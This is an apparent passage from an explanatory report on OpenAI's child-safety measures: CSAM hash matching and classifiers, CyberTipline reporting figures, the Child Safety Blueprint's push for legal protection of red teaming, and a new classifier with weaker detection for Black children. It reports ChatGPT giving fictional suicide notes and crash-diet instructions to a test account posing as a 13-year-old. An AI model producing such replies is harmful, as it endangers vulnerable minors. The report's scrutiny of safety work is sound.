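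The age test was less conclusive than the Institute made it sound. Testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds, then entered about 1,000 prompts over seven days while posing as younger teenagers, sometimes stating that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in conversation but never switched on the teen protections. According to Fried, OpenAI responded that its system uses several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some weaker protections in the meantime. A seven-day test can't show that the system fails after two weeks, but this one does show that a child who has given a false age can spend at least a week without the full protections.

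The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses funding from companies whose products the institute tests, which complicates the assessment a little, though it claims full editorial independence. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* names the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic among the funders. The harsh verdict on ChatGPT suggests that OpenAI's money did not make the assessment lenient, but Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, is also a funder.

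The assessment covers little of the Child Safety team's work. ChatGPT consistently refused romantic and sexual roleplay. It fell below the Institute's 95% standard on three severe harms: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating. The sexual exploitation of minors was not among them, but the Institute did not test image generation, which an offender would use to make sexual images of minors.

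## How the team handles abuse material, and its reporting figures

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, posted on 29 September 2025, is the fullest public account of the team's work. It omits thresholds, staffing and response times, some of which would help offenders, but gives enough detail to follow an image from upload to report.

### From upload to report

When a user uploads a picture to ChatGPT, OpenAI uses hash matching to compare it with known CSAM. The fingerprints come from files flagged by its own child safety team and from a library that Thorn has vetted. In a December 2024 letter to two US senators, Park (2024), OpenAI's head of policy and partnerships for the United States and Canada, wrote that the company also used the list from Take It Down, an NCMEC service for people who fear that nude images of them, taken before they turned 18, are circulating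 online. OpenAI checked image uploads to all its products against that list, except those from customers who met "stringent requirements" for an exemption.

For images on none of these lists, OpenAI runs a Thorn classifier that estimates whether they show abuse. These checks can alert staff and stop the model from answering. Stopping the answer matters because OpenAI had seen users upload CSAM and ask ChatGPT to describe it in detail.

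Human review comes next, and OpenAI says it "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". Only trained experts on the responsible teams can see the material. It is unclear whether a person also checks every match with a known file before OpenAI reports it.

The Child Safety Team then sends a CyberTipline report to NCMEC and bans the account immediately. The report may include the file and information about the user and the child. If there is evidence of ongoing abuse, staff investigate further and send NCMEC a supplemental report for priority handling. Investigators also watch for banned users who open new accounts. When the upload comes through another company's app, OpenAI notifies the developer, who can ban the user. OpenAI bans developers who fail to deal with a persistent problem.

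OpenAI reports requests for CSAM as well as uploads, so a user can be reported even if the model refuses and no image is created. The policy on text is less clear. OpenAI bans people who try to make the model write sexual stories or roleplay about minors, but says it reports those accounts "when apparent CSAM is involved", which suggests that some written material leads to a ban without a report.

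According to OpenAI, by February 2026 Chelsea Carlson's job leading child safety investigations also included developing detection systems and briefing policymakers and police. The investigators therefore help decide how OpenAI finds cases, which is more than the 2024 job listing implied. The Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* lists Carlson on the coalition's board, alongside staff from Google, Meta, Microsoft and other members.

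### The half-year totals

Park's letter gave the totals for the first half of 2024. OpenAI published the totals for the first half of 2025 in a one-page report and the 2026 figures on its *Trust & transparency* page.

| January to June | CyberTipline reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

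Reports rose about 79-fold between the first two periods and by another 69% the following year. Content initially rose only about 23-fold, because the average report in 2025 contained one piece instead of 3.4. If OpenAI had still put 3.4 pieces in each report, it would have sent about 21,700 reports in the first half of 2025. Part of the 79-fold increase may therefore come from how the company divided material between reports.

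In December 2025, OpenAI explained the 23-fold increase in reports by telling WIRED that it had more users, that more of its products accepted image uploads, and that it had invested in more review capacity towards the end of 2024. All three would increase the number of reports even if the proportion of users who abused the service stayed the same. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI did not say how much each factor contributed, and an increase in that proportion could also have contributed.

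The totals also include repeats. OpenAI says in its notes to the 2025 figures that it may send several reports about one user or file, that it counts supplemental reports, and that the same picture can reappear in another account. So the 75,027 reports are not a count of offenders, and certainly not of children. The low figure for 2024 is no better as a measure of abuse, since a company with fewer reviewers and fewer places to upload a picture will find less.

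A more useful figure would be the number of reports that police could act on. NCMEC classes a report as a "referral" if it gives law enforcement enough information to work with, usually user details, the imagery and a possible location. Reports are "informational" if they contain too little information or concern an image that has already gone viral. OpenAI does not separate the two in its published totals.

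### What the AI-related reports contained

NCMEC had a similar problem with reports from the whole industry. *The Work Never Stops* (2026), NCMEC's first summary of the 2025 data, counted more than 133,000 reports that had some link to generative AI but too little information to show how anyone had used it. NCMEC did not name the companies that sent them. It counted Amazon's 1.1 million reports separately.

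An earlier version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page also gave the figure as 133,000, but a later version gives "more than 200,000". The higher number fits the rest of the data better, because NCMEC had about 400,000 AI-related reports excluding Amazon, while its original categories added up to only about 330,000.

OpenAI may well have sent some of the unexplained reports, because it sent so many. Pfefferkorn's January 2026 *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* cites New York Times figures of 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, including 380,000 from Amazon and 75,000 from OpenAI. If all of OpenAI's reports counted as AI-related, it sent roughly 70% of those that did not come from Amazon. That share does not show how well OpenAI filled in its reports. OpenAI is also absent from NCMEC's list of companies whose reports mostly failed to show where an offence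 took place, but a report can identify the user's country and still leave out what the user did with the AI.

The reporting form is part of the problem. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, points out that it had a single "Generative AI" box, which a company might tick for a newly generated image, a text request, a known abuse image uploaded with a prompt, or a file found in training data. Unless the company adds an explanation, the reports look the same. NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year effort to modernise the system, but that the quality of the reports would still depend on the information companies chose to provide.

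Amazon's reports show that a large total can mislead. Amazon said that none of them involved AI-generated material, although press coverage had treated them as reports of large numbers of AI-generated abuse images. The reports came from matching training data against known CSAM, and Amazon had set the matching so loosely that many were false positives. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not be actionable (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only the week before the news broke.

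Of NCMEC's 182,000 reports about offenders and AI-generated CSAM, about 145,000 concerned people who had used an AI tool on an existing CSAM file without a text prompt. Another 30,000 involved a file and a prompt, and only about 7,000 were about users generating or possessing AI-made material. Someone who uploads an abuse image to a chatbot has very likely committed a crime, but without a prompt it is hard to tell what they wanted the AI to do.

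### The public reporting form

People outside OpenAI can also report content. The company announced an online form for this when it released Sora, its video generator, more widely in December 2024. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against harmful content online, tested the form in September 2025.

CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how researchers set up an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. They held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders, sometimes saying the material was for a presentation. On 17 September 2025 they used the form to report the 20 most harmful replies, which included fictional suicide notes and instructions for very low-calorie diets.

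OpenAI sent one response in two weeks, after seven days. The response did not identify the report it concerned, address the harmful reply or offer any way to take the matter further. CCDH's account includes no comment from OpenAI on the test.

This is a poor result for a form that OpenAI recommends to users in the European Union, although 20 reports from one account is a small sample. The test is also weak evidence about the Child Safety team, because none of the reports concerned sexual exploitation and the test does not show which team handles the form. OpenAI may also have read reports that it did not answer.

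### The Child Safety Blueprint and the limit on testing

In April 2026 OpenAI made recommendations on reporting to lawmakers and the industry in *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI*, usually called the Child Safety Blueprint. It recommends that companies include the prompt and file where they can, record whether material is AI-generated, suspected to be AI-generated or of unknown origin, and have a person review cases before reporting them. Reports about grooming should include enough of the conversation to make its meaning clear. These measures would help with the unexplained reports.

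OpenAI also recommends combining material about the same user or incident instead of sending "one report per file". Its own reports averaged one piece of material each in the half-year when it published this advice. This may be consistent with the advice, since banning users immediately after their first upload would leave many with only one file to report. But OpenAI acknowledges sending multiple reports about the same user, so it could probably combine some of them.

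NCMEC and the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown, supported the Blueprint. But in OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint*, Jackson and Brown said that a voluntary framework is only as strong as its specific commitments and the industry's "willingness to be held accountable". The Blueprint offers little of either, because it mostly describes what companies in general should do. Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) was harsher. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group, accused Sam Altman of offering "half-measures" to quiet public anger, and the group complained that the plan ignored a range of other harms. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's approach to children generally, though the Blueprint is explicitly about sexual exploitation.

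OpenAI also used the Blueprint to ask for a change in the law on testing. Companies usually look for weaknesses in a model by red teaming, or trying to make it misbehave before an abuser does. But possessing or creating CSAM is a crime in the United States, so OpenAI points out that companies can't red team with CSAM, even simulated CSAM. A tester who got an image model to produce such a picture would have created illegal material.

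This limits how fully OpenAI can keep its April 2024 promise to stress-test its models for child safety. It can still test for related abuses, and Park's letter mentions red teamers who tried to make sexual deepfakes with Sora. But a model's refusal to make sexual images of adults is only indirect evidence that it will refuse to make them of children. In the Tech Coalition's 2025 survey, 25 of 57 member companies reported some red teaming.

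OpenAI wants states to protect companies that do such testing in good faith, and federal policymakers to allow image-based red teaming with the Department of Justice. It had already backed a similar bill in New York. Someone could use research as an excuse for making abuse images, so the Blueprint would exclude negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct from protection. OpenAI also wants states to make it clearly illegal to attempt to create CSAM, including by prompting a model. Without an exemption, that could put testers at legal risk even when the model refuses.

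### The tools of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released its own classifier for detecting CSAM, free to approved organisations. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* also announced warnings in ChatGPT, guidance for developers and support for police investigators. NCMEC helped design, train and evaluate the classifier, giving OpenAI a lawful way to work with real case data under controlled access.

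The new classifier should mainly benefit OpenAI's reviewers by giving them fewer false alarms to check. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that it would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive images. The classifier can also indicate whether an image may be AI-generated, which would help OpenAI fill in its reports to NCMEC.

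The tool does not work equally well for all children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, drew attention to results that OpenAI had published with it. The tool's main signal detected about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If real uploads resemble the test images, the tool is more likely to miss abuse of Black children. Rodriguez and colleagues praised OpenAI for publishing the results and noted that no competitor had released comparable figures.

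The praise is not wholly independent, because one of the article's writers, Camille François, belongs to ROOST, a group that builds free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the launch. But ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) acknowledges other weaknesses, including poorer results for the youngest children and a lack of testing on video. ROOST also expects that better tools may increase the number of reports to hotlines even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

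The ChatGPT warnings could have the opposite effect on OpenAI's own totals. When someone tries to find abuse material, ChatGPT now explains the consequences and points them towards help. OpenAI deletes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, account closure or a report to the authorities. In September 2025, OpenAI had said that it immediately banned and reported anyone who uploaded or requested CSAM.

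OpenAI may be keeping that rule for uploads and requests to create CSAM, and using the warnings only for people looking for material elsewhere. If the warnings also replace some immediate bans and reports, its totals could fall even if abuse does not. The Tech Coalition says similar warnings on Google, based partly on research at the University of Kent, have measurably reduced harmful searches. A Kent researcher advised OpenAI on its version.
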